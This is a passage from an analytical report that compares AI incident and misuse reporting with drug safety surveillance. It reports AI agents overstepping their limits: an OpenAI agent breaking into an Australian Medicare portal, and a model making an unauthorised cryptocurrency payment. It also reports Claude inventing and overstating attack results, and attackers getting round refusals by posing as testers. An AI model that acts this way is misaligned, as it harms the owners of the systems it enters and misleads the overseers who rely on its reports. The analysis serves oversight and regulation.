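The most important finding for a capability rating is that some of the attacks worked. A good score on a simulated network doesn't show whether the skill carries over to real organisations. This case removes much of that doubt, at least for a model inside software built by a well-resourced group. It also bears on the remaining risk, because the operators got past Claude's training to refuse by posing as defensive testers. But Claude often overstated what it had achieved and sometimes invented results, such as passwords that didn't work, so people had to check its claims.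 Anthropic saw this as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, though the finding is about models from 2025.

Some security researchers were unconvinced. Kevin Beaumont complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces other organisations can use to check whether the same attackers have been in their systems. Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, told Ars Technica that he didn't believe attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else. Critics also pointed out that the group had relied mainly on familiar hacking tools, which Anthropic acknowledged.

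Tentler's doubt is the easiest of these to answer, because the group had built its own framework around Claude, and good scaffolding can make a large difference. The lack of technical detail is a more serious problem, because outsiders have to take Anthropic's word for almost everything, including the figure of 80 to 90%. That figure also depends on what is being counted. By working time alone, the human share of the sequence above would be between 1% and 14%.

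It is also unclear how much Claude added. A state-sponsored group could have attacked the same organisations without AI, and Anthropic does not compare the results with what such a group would normally achieve. Claude may have made possible some intrusions that would otherwise have failed, or it may mostly have saved the attackers time. Saving attackers time is harmful, but it is weaker evidence that a model has crossed a capability threshold. A developer with the logs could investigate by rebuilding the framework in a closed test environment and comparing how people perform with and without the model.

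### The breach of an Australian Medicare portal

On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending got into non-public parts of a website that provides statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency that runs the site, about the breach in September. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reconstructs the timing from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages released to parliament.

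| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness in the site | 88 |
| About 19 September | The Prime Minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |

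Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* that OpenAI found the breach while reviewing old training runs. It had begun the review because its agents had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, in July. Its email to Services Australia went to an inbox for tips from the public and sat unread for almost 36 hours. Kobie (2026) reports in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained about the delay. More than half of the delay may have passed before anyone at OpenAI knew there was something to report.

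The agent retrieved internal files and left some of its own on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. Stanciuc reported that it obtained login credentials, but OpenAI told the agency, in an email quoted by Information Age, that there was no evidence of this.

Any count of incidents is provisional while the search for them is still under way. OpenAI named four affected Australian agencies in late September, and by 2 October it had notified a sixth government website. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026), a blog post relaying a Guardian story, reports that the review covers 50 petabytes of records and costs more than $500,000 a day.

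The breach is only indirect evidence about released models. OpenAI explained in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that it happened during internal training and evaluation, and that the agent lacked the usual safeguards of a public product. It therefore does not show that a released model's safeguards failed. The breach is still evidence about propensity, because an agent with an ordinary research question and no malicious instructions broke into a system to look for the answer. If OpenAI released a model with the same or similar weights, the incident would be relevant to that model's rating, but a regulator would need to know which model it was.

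OpenAI did identify the model family in another case. Forlini reported that a model in the GPT-5.6 Sol family made an unauthorised payment from somebody else's cryptocurrency wallet during a test in June, after questioning in its written reasoning whether it had permission. This is consistent with Sol's frequent use of the forbidden shortcut in OpenAI's hacking test. When an incident agrees with a laboratory result, the two together are stronger evidence than either alone, because the incident didn't depend on a trap that the model might have recognised.

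### Why ten reports can mean opposite things

Suppose a developer confirms ten cases of criminals using its model for hacking in March and another ten in September. The invented numbers below show two situations that could have produced the September figure.

| | March | September, if detection is unchanged | September, if attackers hide better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions with the model | 2 million | 20 million | 20 million |
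| Confirmed reports | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Share of cases that anyone reports | 50% | 50% | 1% |
| Actual cases | 20 | 20 | 1,000 |
| Cases per million sessions | 10 | 1 | 50 |

Someone who sees only the ten reports can't tell whether misuse per session in September was ten times rarer than in March or five times as common.

The figures a developer needs from misuse and incident reports depend on the kind of rating. A single confirmed case can show that a model has a dangerous capability, however many harmless sessions there were. A developer needs the rate of incidents per session to estimate propensity or to compare the safeguards of two models. The remaining risk depends on the total harm. If reports are level between March and September while the number of sessions grows, and detection is unchanged, the total harm is the same even though each session has become safer.

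Developers know how much people use their models, but outsiders rarely get a usage figure to compare with the number of incidents, and even a published total may not help. OpenAI told Services Australia that its review covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Dividing the 19 listed incidents by that number would give a rate of less than one per 50 million runs, which would be meaningless because the review was unfinished, OpenAI had left out at least one case that resembled others, and many of the runs may have given the agent no opportunity to do harm.

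Duplicate reports make incident counts unreliable. The AI Incident Database has grouped five reports of the Medicare breach into one incident, which it dates to 18 June, while Information Age gives 19 June. The breach took place before dawn in eastern Australia, when it was still the previous day in California. Software that matched reports by date could easily have counted it twice. There is also no obviously right number of incidents, because the same agent had tried to get into another Australian health agency's site before it turned to Medicare. The 15,000 edits to the German wiki could likewise count as one incident or thousands.

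Publicity can produce a surge of reports even when models' behaviour has not changed. The Hugging Face breach prompted OpenAI to search its old records, so a chart of incidents by date of discovery would show a surge in August and September, although most of the incidents on its list happened in May or June. The agents may have behaved unusually badly in May and June, or OpenAI may have searched the records from those months most thoroughly. OpenAI has since blocked models from the live internet during training and evaluation, which would reduce later incidents even if the models' tendencies stayed the same.

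Better detection also raises the count. Anthropic gives code names to the groups it catches. Its November 2025 report covered one such group, while Malpedia, a catalogue of malicious software run by Germany's Fraunhofer institute, tags Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report with 37. The increase could reflect more misuse, better monitoring, or the fact that the first report was a case study and the second a general survey. A developer that monitors carefully will find more misuse than one that doesn't, so a simple count will make the careful developer look worse.

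Attackers try to keep their activity out of misuse reports. They can spread their work over several accounts or companies so that no developer sees enough of it to become suspicious, or they can switch to an open-weight model. If reports fall after a developer tightens its filters, the attackers may have gone elsewhere. In that case, the remaining risk from that developer's model has fallen, but the public may be no safer.

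### The case for adverse event reporting

Governments could address some of these problems by collecting reports in a standard form, as they do for drugs. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues at Stanford make the fullest case for this in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (2025). They argue that developers know far more than regulators about how their models behave in use, and that lawmakers without this information may write rules against the wrong harms. Licensing and audits need money and expert staff from the outset, whereas a reporting system can start small. Developers also have less discretion than when they periodically assess their own risks, because an actual event triggers each report.

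Gailmard and colleagues examined 21 studies of American reporting systems and compared the design of 11 systems in areas such as medicine, transport and computer security. They recommend a two-tier system in which developers must report a short list of severe events, such as security breaches and failures that endanger safety, and users and other companies can report lesser problems voluntarily. If the mandatory list were too broad, important reports would be hard to find among trivial ones.

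To encourage honesty, they also propose protecting developers that report promptly from some penalties, unless the developer was wilfully negligent or committed misconduct. They cite NASA's aviation reporting system, which protects pilots who report safety problems from some penalties, including licence suspension. Regulators would share anonymised data with researchers, who have sometimes found harmful drug reactions before the FDA did. Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025), a policy brief by three of the same researchers, adds that the government could build the system gradually without creating a large new agency.

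Gailmard and colleagues concede that reports can't show how large a risk is without figures on how much people use a model, and that people can report only what they recognise. The second limit was serious in the Medicare case, where a reporting duty would have achieved nothing until OpenAI looked through its records. Drug regulators have the same difficulty, since doctors report only a fraction of the harm that medicines cause.

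Another objection is that the two-tier system requires reports only of severe events, so its best evidence may come too late for ratings to prevent disasters. Minor cases and near misses are more useful for reopening a rating in time. The cryptocurrency payment, for example, did little damage but showed something about how the model behaves. Reports of such cases might well be voluntary under the Stanford proposal, and OpenAI's silence about the German wiki shows how a developer can leave cases out of a voluntary system. However, the researchers recommend regular reviews of what developers must report, which would let a regulator add a type of near miss once it had proved informative.

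They would also send reports through existing agencies where possible, such as the FDA for medical device failures and the aviation system for aviation failures. This avoids duplicate paperwork, but it could scatter the evidence about a single model among agencies that each see only one or two odd cases. To prevent this, they propose cross-referencing reports and perhaps creating a central office. To be useful for reopening a rating, each report would also have to identify the exact model and version, the tools it had, and the safeguards in place.

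Protection from penalties might also let a developer that was careless but not wilfully negligent escape punishment by reporting quickly. That seems worth accepting while regulators depend on developers for most of what they know. Publishing the reports is riskier, because a detailed account of successful misuse could teach others to repeat it. Regulators could keep the details confidential and publish summaries, but outsiders would then find the claims harder to check.

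### Reporting duties in Europe and California

The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary way for developers of general-purpose models to comply with the AI Act, already sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents. They appear in Commitment 9 of the safety and security chapter, which applies to the most advanced models. In the text published in July 2025, the deadlines run from when a developer learns that its model was involved in an incident. The first report is due within 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death, and 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The developer must send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

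The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* states that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. It also says that developers are expected to keep relevant records before an incident occurs, since the information may be lost or overwritten by the time they learn of it.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025 and in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The definition is narrow, covering tampering with or theft of model weights, or loss of control of a model, only if someone is killed or injured as a result. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure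 more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A model deceiving its developer to evade controls also counts if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. In September 2026, two academics, Rob Reich and Deirdre Mulligan, published recommendations to the California Department of Technology on implementing the law, according to Stanford HAI.

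Neither the espionage campaign nor the Medicare breach appears to meet California's definition, since neither caused known injury or damage on that scale. They fit Europe's category of serious cybersecurity breaches better, although it is doubtful whether the Code covers an internal model's intrusion into an Australian website. If it did, and OpenAI learned of the breach on 12 August, the first report would have been due by 17 August, 24 days before OpenAI wrote to Services Australia. But that report would have gone to European authorities, and the Australians might still have had to wait to be told.

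Both sets of deadlines start only when the developer discovers the incident or its model's part in it, so neither would have shortened the weeks before OpenAI noticed the breach. Forlini reported that OpenAI has since extended its monitoring for misaligned behaviour to all its evaluation and reinforcement learning runs. If the monitoring works, it should help OpenAI discover such incidents sooner.

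## How do drug regulators decide whether a noisy signal deserves action?

Drug regulators receive far more reports, and those reports have most of the same faults. The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which supervises medicines in the European Union, received almost 1.8 million reports of suspected side effects in its EudraVigilance database in 2025, according to its *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026). Fronteras Desk's *Study raises concerns about FDA evidence and transparency* puts the FDA's annual total at 780,000 in 2011 and more than 2.3 million in 2021.

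Both agencies use these reports mainly to choose what to investigate. They need little evidence to start looking at a drug and usually want more before they change anything, though often not much more.

### From a report to a decision

The FDA's *Collaborative Identification, Evaluation, and Resolution of a Newly Identified Safety Signal (NISS)* (2020) sets out the American procedure. A signal can come from adverse event reports, a trial, a medical journal, a foreign regulator or a patient's blog. It has to suggest a new link between a drug and a harm, or something new about a known link, with "sufficient likelihood to justify further action to verify". The FDA used to define a signal as more harmful events than expected. The 2020 definition dropped that condition, so a few unusual cases can now qualify without any statistics.

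An FDA employee who spots a signal starts by searching a central database. If colleagues are already working on the same problem, the employee passes the new information to them. If they have closed the file, the employee reopens it. The FDA then generally allows 45 days to decide whether the signal deserves a full evaluation. The checks at this stage are crude. Staff count the reports, estimate how many people take the drug, and do a first search of the literature. One person can close the file with two or three sentences of explanation. The FDA calls a signal closed this way "indeterminate", and staff can set a date to look at it again.

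If the signal survives, an FDA team judges how urgent it is. The team has six months for an "important potential risk" and twelve for any other, and can get up to six more if it is waiting for a company's data or an expert committee. In an emergency, where people have died and quick action could save others, the agency's leaders set the timetable. The team reads the reports in full, goes back to the trial data and may order an analysis of health records. One official then classifies the risk as identified, indeterminate or refuted, and decides whether to act. The FDA can act on an indeterminate risk, before it knows whether the drug caused the harm.

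The European procedure has more stages. EMA's *Questions & answers on signal management* (2026) lists six: detection, validation, confirmation, prioritisation, assessment and a recommendation. Its *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX* (2017) defines each. To validate a signal, staff check that the documents contain enough evidence of a possible causal link to justify further analysis. A second regulator then has 30 days to decide whether the signal should go to the Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee (PRAC), which brings together safety experts from the member states. If PRAC wants more data, it usually gives the company two months to reply and itself 60 days to assess the answer.

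PRAC can then recommend steps such as routine monitoring, a new study, a label change, a letter to doctors, or a formal review of the drug's licence, which can end in restriction or withdrawal. EMA allows protective measures before the assessment is finished if the risk looks serious enough.

The early checks correspond to deciding whether to reopen an AI model's rating, and the later assessment corresponds to deciding whether to change it. Regulators can require little evidence at the first stage because a mistake there wastes only some staff time.

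### The proportional reporting ratio

Nobody can read two million reports closely, so software picks out combinations of a drug and an event that turn up together unusually often. This is disproportionality analysis, and its simplest measure is the proportional reporting ratio (PRR). Take an invented database:

| | Reports naming the event | All reports |
|---|---|---|
| The drug | 20 | 1,000 |
| All other drugs | 1,000 | 200,000 |

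The event appears in 2% of the drug's reports and 0.5% of everyone else's:

PRR = (20 / 1,000) / (1,000 / 200,000) = 0.02 / 0.005 = 4

If the drug's reports resembled the rest, about five of them would name the event. There are 20.

The usual screening criteria come from a 2001 paper by Stephen Evans, Patrick Waller and Stephen Davis, who worked with British reports. They proposed a ratio of at least 2, at least three reports, and a chi-squared value of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the counts depart from what chance would produce, and luck alone gives a value of 4 or more a little less than once in 20 tries. The invented drug passes easily, with a chi-squared value over 40. A drug with only 150 reports, three of them of the event, also has a ratio of 4 and passes with a chi-squared value of about 4.1, but it would fall below the three-report minimum if one of those three turned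 out to be a duplicate.

Evans and his colleagues tried the criteria on 15 newly marketed drugs and got 481 signals. About 70% were known side effects, and another 13% probably came from the patients' illnesses. The remaining 17% needed further evaluation. The high share of known side effects shows that the method finds real effects, but it also means that regulators already know about most of what it flags.

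Low thresholds produce more alarms than staff can investigate, and high ones delay or prevent the discovery of real reactions. EMA's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017) advises organisations to test their thresholds on their own database, because the choice of threshold affects the results much more than the choice of formula. To cut false alarms, EMA prefers raising the minimum number of reports to raising the required ratio, since a real side effect may increase a patient's risk only modestly. It also notes that a smaller share of alarms prove real as a drug gets older. Draft FDA guidance, described in Citeline's *Postmarketing Safety*, also concentrates effort early, with staff screening the reports on certain drugs weekly for the first three years after approval.

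### Why a ratio of 4 is not a fourfold risk

The PRR compares shares of reports, and a risk is a share of patients. The ratio can therefore move a long way while the number of people harmed stays the same. The invented drug shows how:

| What happens | Reports naming the event | PRR |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 of 1,000 | 4 |
| A new coating ends 500 reports of stomach pain | 20 of 500 | 8 |
| A news story prompts 20 more people to report the event | 40 of 1,020 | 7.8 |
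| Patients send in 3,000 extra reports of nausea | 20 of 4,000 | 1 |

In the last row, the drug's other side effects hide the signal, although just as many people suffer the event as before.

A high ratio can also come from the illness rather than the treatment. A likely example appears in *Unveiling the hidden risk of caspofungin*, a study of an antifungal drug that hospitals give to very sick patients. The study gives a ratio of almost 21 for septic shock, based on 81 reports. Septic shock is a collapse caused by infection, and people on caspofungin often have a dangerous infection already. The analysts had tried to exclude events that the underlying disease could explain, but septic shock remained in the results.

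The editorial *Pharmacoepidemiology in chronic diseases* argues that such ratios reflect the reporting process as much as the drug. It suggests repeating the analysis in another country's database, where doctors' habits and news coverage differ. *Mechanism-aware and safety-validated AI for drug repurposing* adds duplicates, under-reporting and the patient's other medicines to the list of distortions. The ratio is still useful for deciding what to look at first. EMA cites research in which higher ratios tended to go with higher risks in properly controlled studies.

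Regulators can calculate the PRR without knowing how many people took the drug. That makes it attractive for AI incidents, where usage figures are hard to get. But it requires a large stock of reports that name the product and describe the harm in standard terms, and the public collections of AI incidents don't yet provide that.

### Small counts and Bayesian shrinkage

A ratio of 4 based on one report deserves much less attention than a ratio of 4 based on 200. Bayesian methods account for this by assuming that most drugs and events are unrelated, so the true ratio for most pairs is near 1. The estimate for each pair starts there and moves closer to the observed ratio as reports accumulate. Statisticians call this shrinkage because it pulls extreme ratios based on few reports back toward 1.

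The World Health Organization's monitoring centre in Uppsala, Sweden, uses a simple version that adds half a report to both the observed and the expected number before dividing.

| Observed reports | Expected reports | Plain ratio | Ratio after shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 4 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 3.0 |
| 20 | 5 | 4 | 3.7 |
| 200 | 50 | 4 | 4.0 |

Analysts then usually look at the lower end of the plausible range instead of the estimate, which again gives lower values to events with few reports. In the caspofungin study, two events have a PRR close to 4, but the Bayesian lower bound is 3.85 for the one with 504 reports and 2.28 for the one with nine.

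The event with 504 reports was "drug ineffective" and the one with nine was anaphylactic shock, which can kill within minutes. A regulator would probably want to read the nine reports first. Shrinkage corrects for chance but ignores how serious the event is, so EMA recommends filtering the results with a list of medically important events.

### How many signals lead to action?

In 2025 EMA's staff reviewed 1,201 potential signals in detail. About 68% came from screening EudraVigilance and 27% from the scientific literature. EMA reports what had become of them by the end of the year:

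| Outcome | Potential signals | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Closed without validation | 894 | 74.4% |
| Kept under observation | 99 | 8.2% |
| Still under review | 175 | 14.6% |
| Sent to PRAC and assessed | 33 | 2.7% |

National regulators sent PRAC another 27 signals, for a total of 60. PRAC had finished assessing 39 of them. It recommended a new or revised warning on the label for 26, about two thirds, and routine monitoring for 12. The remaining one led to a formal review. So EMA dismisses most potential signals early, but most of those that PRAC finishes assessing lead to some action. The pattern was similar in PRAC's first six years. Citeline reported that European regulators assessed 26,000 potential signals in that period and PRAC issued 453 recommendations.

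The best-known American figures look very different. *Characterization and corroboration of safety signals* (Dhodapkar et al., 2022) followed 603 potential signals that the FDA published between 2008 and 2019. By December 2021 the agency had resolved 413 of them, and 322 of those (78%) had led to regulatory action. Nearly all the actions included a label change.

The contrast with EMA's 2.7% arises mostly because EMA counts every drug-event pair that its staff examined in detail, while the American list contains only signals of serious risks that the FDA thought worth publishing. Any statistic on how often AI developers change a rating after reopening it will be ambiguous in the same way. A developer that re-rates one model after checking a hundred weak leads will have a lower rate of changes than one that re-rates one after checking two, but it may be more careful.

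The 78% also doesn't measure how many signals turned out to be true. Dhodapkar and colleagues searched for other evidence on the 82 signals from 2014 and 2015. They found relevant publications for 57 of the resolved signals, but at least one study supported the FDA's decision for only 17 (30%) of those. Sentinel, the FDA's system for searching insurance claims and health records for harms, had published relevant assessments for four of the signals, and none of the assessments supported the agency's action.

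The missing support for the other warnings leaves open whether they were right. Schneider (2022), in *Study highlights lack of transparency in FDA's regulatory safety actions*, explains that the researchers did not accept case reports as support, and 70% of the publications were case reports or collections of them. A very rare side effect may never be studied on a larger scale, and the FDA also sees full reports and trial data that outsiders don't. Joseph Ross, the senior researcher, complained to Schneider that the FDA had documented little evidence beyond case reports for its label changes, so outsiders can't tell whether a warning was well founded or hasty.

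There is also no agreed test for which signals were real. *Drug safety assessment in clinical trials* points out that American law lets the FDA add a warning when there is "reasonable evidence of a causal association", and that what counts as reasonable is open to interpretation. In 2009, the agency relied on case reports for about two thirds of its major safety actions, which include boxed warnings and withdrawals.

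### What tips a decision

FDA staff rank a potential risk by how serious the harm is, how many people take the drug, and how likely each of them is to be harmed. A fatal reaction in one patient out of 50,000 would kill 100 people if five million took the drug. A rash in one patient out of 100 would also affect 100 people if 10,000 took the drug, but regulators would give the deaths higher priority.

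The agency then considers the disease and the other treatments for it. Doctors accept a risk of liver damage from a cancer drug that they would not accept from a hay fever tablet. EMA similarly considers what would happen to patients who stopped the treatment. Restricting a drug on weak evidence does little harm if patients have a good substitute, but without one, a false alarm can do as much harm as the suspected side effect.

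How much evidence a regulator needs that a drug causes an event depends heavily on how common the event is without the drug. Anaphylaxis comes on soon after a dose, through a known mechanism, and rarely happens without a trigger, so the FDA will accept a number of well-documented reports as adequate evidence that a drug causes it. Many older people have heart attacks whatever drugs they take, so individual reports can't show how many the drug caused. For events between these extremes, EMA's assessors look for cases in which the symptoms stopped when the patient stopped taking the drug and returned when the patient resumed it. They also look for a larger effect at higher doses and a plausible biological mechanism.

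AI incidents also vary in how clearly their cause can be identified. Logs of a model breaking into a website leave no doubt that the model did it. But if a man harms himself after weeks of conversation with a chatbot, the developer may not be able to tell whether he would have done so anyway, just as a regulator may not be able to tell whether a patient taking a drug would have had a heart attack without it.

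Evidence from a second, independent source helps a great deal, but regulators often don't have it. *Recommendations to Enable Broader Use of Real‐World Evidence to Inform Decision‐Making* cites a review of more than 2,400 drug safety signals from 1986 to 2019, of which only 2.9% rested on epidemiological data. Searching health records for new signals has not worked especially well. One pilot study found around 500 statistical signals in British family doctors' records, and its reviewers closed more than 400 of them at the validation stage.

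Drug companies' searches of the regulators' own database have added almost nothing. From 2018 to 2025, some companies had to monitor this database, EudraVigilance, for selected substances and report what they found. EMA received 61 separate notifications, judged 13 valid and confirmed one. The companies had other channels for reporting safety problems, so these figures cover only this scheme, which the EU has now ended.

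The last consideration is how much harm the action could do. One of PRAC's 2025 decisions was to add eyelash growth to the label of afatinib, a lung cancer drug. That addition does no harm if it is mistaken, but restricting the drug on the same evidence would be absurd. This probably explains much of Dhodapkar's finding that the FDA acts on most of the signals it publishes, usually by taking the mildest action it has.

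### Varenicline

A boxed warning has much more serious consequences than a line of text, because it can put doctors and patients off a drug altogether. The FDA approved varenicline, which Pfizer sells as Chantix, in 2006. The drug partly activates the same brain receptors as nicotine, so smokers crave cigarettes less and get less pleasure from them. By late 2007 the agency was receiving reports of depression, aggression and suicide in people who took it. A musician's violent death in Texas that September had put the drug in the news.

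The signal had most of the features that lead regulators to act. The reported harms included suicide, millions of people had taken varenicline, and the drug acts on the brain, so an effect on mood was plausible. Some patients had symptoms that nicotine withdrawal could not explain, because they had kept smoking while taking the drug. Other reports could have reflected withdrawal, which makes people irritable and low, or the higher rates of depression and suicide already found among smokers. Smokers also had other aids to quitting, such as nicotine patches. In July 2009, after receiving reports of 98 suicides and 188 attempts, the FDA required a boxed warning on varenicline and on bupropion, another drug for quitting.

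It also required the manufacturers to run a trial. Meanwhile, observational evidence began to cast doubt on the signal. David Gunnell and colleagues studied about 80,000 British patients in 2009 and found no clear sign that varenicline raised the risk of self-harm compared with nicotine products. In two FDA-sponsored studies reported in 2011, varenicline users were hospitalized for psychiatric reasons no more often than nicotine patch users. The agency kept the warning, reasoning that many of the reported episodes would never have led to a hospital stay.

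The trial, called EAGLES, appeared in *The Lancet* in 2016. Robert Anthenelli and colleagues assigned 8,144 smokers at random to varenicline, bupropion, a nicotine patch or a placebo. About half had a history of psychiatric illness. The researchers counted moderate and severe psychiatric events:

| | Varenicline | Bupropion | Patch | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No psychiatric history | 1.3% | 2.2% | 2.5% | 2.4% |
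| Psychiatric history | 6.5% | 6.7% | 5.2% | 4.9% |

The placebo results show why the original reports were so hard to interpret. Almost 5% of the smokers with a psychiatric history had such an event while taking no active drug. If they had been taking varenicline outside a trial, their doctors might reasonably have reported the event. Among smokers with this history, the rate was 1.6 percentage points higher on varenicline than on placebo, but the margin of error ran from 0.4 points below to 3.6 above. The only suicide in the trial was in the placebo group.

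In September 2016, ten of the FDA's 19 outside advisers voted to remove the boxed warning from varenicline. The other nine wanted to keep or reword it, and they had some reason for caution. The EAGLES trial could rule out a large effect on psychiatric problems in general, but not a small effect on suicide. About 2,000 people took varenicline in the trial, and even if none of 2,000 people has an event, its true rate could still be as high as about one in 670. The FDA removed the box that December and left an ordinary warning on the label.

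At the end of treatment, about 34% of the varenicline group had stopped smoking, compared with 23% on the patch and 13% on placebo. For every 100 smokers who used a patch instead because of the warning, roughly ten fewer would have quit by that point, and for every 100 who used nothing, about 21 fewer. Smoking kills around half of those who never quit, so the false alarm may well have led to deaths, although nobody knows how many people it deterred from taking varenicline.

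The 2009 decision was defensible, because the evidence then was alarming and the FDA left the drug on sale. The delay is harder to defend, because the warning stood for more than seven years, much of that time spent waiting for one trial. An AI developer can usually rerun a test in weeks, so it has far less excuse for leaving a precautionary rating unexamined.

### Rosiglitazone

The signal about rosiglitazone, a diabetes drug sold as Avandia, came from clinical trials rather than individual reports. In 2007, Steven Nissen and Kathy Wolski pooled 42 trials and found that the drug raised the odds of a heart attack by 43%. The estimate rested on few events, 86 heart attacks with the drug and 72 without it, in groups of different sizes. The FDA added a boxed warning that year. In September 2010 it restricted the drug to patients whose diabetes could not be controlled with other drugs, and on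 the same day the EMA recommended suspending it.

A large trial of rosiglitazone, RECORD, had found no overall increase in heart attacks, but its participants and doctors knew which drug each participant was taking, and critics doubted the results. Researchers at Duke University re-examined the trial's records and reached much the same conclusion. The FDA lifted most of the restrictions in 2013 and the rest in 2015, but the drug never returned to the European market.

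Whether this was a false alarm is still arguable. In 2020, Joshua Wallach and colleagues re-analysed data on individual patients and found a 33% increase in a combined measure of heart problems. Heart failure, a risk already listed on the label, accounted for most of it, and the estimated increase in heart attacks was too uncertain to be conclusive. Both agencies could be strict because pioglitazone, a similar drug, was available. Most patients had switched to other treatments by the time the FDA lifted its restriction, so the change made little practical difference.

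### Recent reversals

Regulators have withdrawn several more precautions since 2025. In January 2026 the FDA asked the makers of Wegovy and two other weight-loss injections to delete a warning about suicidal thoughts. The warning was based on experience with older weight-loss drugs, and a review of 91 trials found no sign of the effect in the new ones. A precaution based on similar products is easy to justify at approval, when there is little other evidence, but it needs checking once the product has its own record. The same applies to an AI model's first risk rating if it was based on the model's resemblance to its predecessor.

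In November 2025 the FDA began removing boxed warnings about heart disease, breast cancer and dementia from hormone treatments for menopause. The warnings dated from 2003 and were based on a large trial whose participants were 63 on average, while most women start treatment around 50. The trial found real risks in the women it studied, but the FDA put the warnings on products for everyone. Critics of the removal objected that the agency had consulted a specially chosen panel instead of its usual advisory committee.

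Two regulators reached different decisions about Ixchiq, a live vaccine against chikungunya, a viral disease spread by mosquitoes. EMA lists the vaccine among its 2025 signals because some elderly people needed hospital treatment after receiving it. In May 2025 the agency temporarily barred its use in people aged 65 and over. It lifted the ban in July, advising doctors to give the vaccine only where the risk of infection was significant. The FDA lifted its own recommended pause for older people in early August, but suspended the vaccine's American licence less than three weeks later, after further reports of serious illness. The vaccine had more to offer the European public than the American public, because Europe had just had a severe outbreak on the French island of Réunion and the United States had not.

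Removed warnings like these show that false alarms happen, but labels probably still carry many more mistaken warnings than regulators have ever removed. A warning usually comes off only after someone pays for a study large enough to clear the drug, and for most drugs nobody does. Once the patent has expired, the manufacturer has little to gain from an expensive trial, and regulators get far less blame for keeping an unnecessary warning than for removing a necessary one.

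## How often do drug regulators miss harms or find them late?

A false alarm like the one about varenicline is discovered when someone funds a large enough trial. Missed harms are harder to count because some remain undetected. Researchers have instead counted the drugs found to have serious problems after approval and measured how long the discoveries took. About a third of the new drugs that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010 later received a new boxed warning, prompted a public safety notice or were withdrawn. The first of these actions typically came about four years after approval.

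### Why trials miss harms

Suppose a company gives a drug to n patients and none of them has liver failure. If each patient has a chance p of liver failure, the chance that all n escape it is (1 − p)^n. The largest p that is still reasonably compatible with such a result is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small values of p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

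p ≈ 3 / n

By the rule of three, if a trial of 3,000 patients finds no cases of liver failure, the true rate could still be as high as one in 1,000. At that rate, there would be 2,000 cases among two million users. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who might conclude from a series of operations without a complication that complications never happen.

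*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that the rule also applies to subgroups. The limits are much looser there because subgroups contain fewer patients. If only 150 of the 3,000 patients were over 80, the rate in that age group could be as high as one in 50. The same calculation works for tests of an AI model's propensity to misbehave. A model that never breaks the rules in 300 test runs could still break them once in every 100 runs, even if it behaves the same way in tests as in real use.

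The rule of three doesn't help with harms that are already common, because some patients will have them whether or not they take the drug. Suppose 1% of patients have a heart attack in a normal year, and a drug raises that to 1.5%. If a company gives the drug to 1,500 people for a year and a placebo to another 1,500, it should expect about 22 heart attacks in the drug group and 15 in the placebo group. Differences that size often arise by chance, so the trial would fail to show a statistically significant effect about three times out of four. Yet if a million people took the drug, it would cause 5,000 extra heart attacks a year.

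Trials are also short, and companies choose who takes part. A harm that appears after two years of treatment won't show up in a six-month trial, and doctors may prescribe the drug to people quite unlike the participants. *Timing of New Black Box Warnings and Withdrawals for Prescription Medications* (Lasser, Allen and colleagues, 2002) gives the example of cisapride, which the FDA approved for night-time acid reflux in adults. Many paediatricians then prescribed it to infants, 24 of whom reportedly died.

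Sometimes trials reveal the harm and the FDA approves the drug anyway. The FDA approved alosetron, a drug for irritable bowel syndrome, in February 2000, although researchers had already linked it to a dangerous inflammation of the colon. It was off the market by November. In such cases the regulator has misjudged a known risk, and a larger trial might not have changed the decision.

### How many drugs run into trouble after approval?

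Lasser and colleagues searched 26 annual volumes of the standard American reference book of drug labels for boxed warnings added after a drug first appeared. Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017), in *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, followed a later group of drugs until February 2017 and also counted safety communications, which are public FDA notices about a new risk. Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues (2026), in *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval*, studied cancer drugs that the FDA had approved on early evidence, such as shrinking tumours, before anyone had shown that patients lived longer.

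| Study | Drugs | Actions counted | Drugs affected | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasser and colleagues | 548 approved 1975–1999 | New boxed warnings and withdrawals | 10% | Half of the actions within 7 years |
| Downing and colleagues | 222 approved 2001–2010 | The same, plus safety communications | 32% | First action after a median of 4.2 years |
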